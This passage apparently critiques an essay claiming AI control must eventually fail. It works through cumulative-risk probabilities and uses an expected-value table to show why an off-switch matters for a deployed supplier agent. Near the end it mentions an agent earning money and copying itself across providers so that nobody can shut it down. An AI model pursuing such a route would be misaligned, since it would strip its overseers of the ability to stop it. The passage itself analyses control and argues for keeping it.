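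The fourth step follows from the second only if the third is true. Nearly every position in a room is outside a small bowl, but a marble in the bowl rolls back to the bottom after a gentle push. Likewise, whether the machine stays safe depends on how it moves among its possible states, not just on how many of them are safe. The essay asserts that the controls would become less effective over time but doesn't prove it.

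The comparison with perpetual motion is also weaker than it looks. A perpetual motion machine is impossible because it has to do work without outside energy, but a controlled AI system can draw on electricity, new information and people who repair its controls. The laws of physics don't rule out this maintenance, though it may still fail.

Whether failure is certain depends on how the risk changes. A constant yearly risk makes failure almost certain in the long run. But if the risk is 1% in the first year and people improve the controls enough to halve it every year, the chance that the system ever fails is only about 2%. As long as the risk is always below 100%, failure is certain only if the yearly risks add up to infinity.

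Even if a system is certain to fail eventually, the failure may be a long way off. If the yearly risk is 1% divided by the number of the year, the risks add up to infinity, so failure is certain, but they add up very slowly. The chance of a failure is about 7% in the first thousand years and 13% in the first million. Nobody knows which pattern AI systems will follow, and the risk could rise as they become more capable.

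A commenter on the essay points out that humanity also keeps learning and changing, so the same reasoning would apply to people controlling themselves. The commenter doesn't find this reassuring, because more intelligence brings both greater dangers and better ways to deal with them. They reject only part of the argument, since they also think people can't keep control of much more intelligent systems for long.

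The essay describes a machine that runs by itself and removes threats to its operation, so nobody can stop it. Its conclusion applies less directly to the supplier agent, because the agent's company can inspect it, repair it and end its access.

### No end date and no off-switch

Running a system without an end date is very different from running one that nobody can stop, even if both are equally reliable. Suppose an agent is worth $20,000 a year to its company. Each year there is a 1% chance that its work turns harmful, because of a fault or because the company's needs have changed, and from then on the agent costs the company $50,000 a year. If the company has a working off-switch, it notices the problem and stops the agent at the end of the first harmful year.

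| Year | Expected value that year with an off-switch | Expected value that year without one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $17,600 | $13,300 |
| 50 | $11,800 | −$7,600 |
| 100 | $7,100 | −$24,400 |

Without an off-switch, the agent does more harm than good on average from the 34th year, even though its yearly risk never rises. An off-switch keeps the agent's expected value from dropping below zero, although that value still falls over time. The company therefore doesn't need to choose an end date in advance, as long as somebody notices when the agent has become harmful and can stop it without unacceptable losses.

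An agent could earn its own money and keep copies of itself with several computing providers, so that no single person or company could shut it down. But a system can also become impossible to shut down in practice while it runs in one data centre with a working off-switch. If a hospital has dismissed the staff who knew how to schedule operations without its AI system, its managers may decide every year that they can't do without the system.
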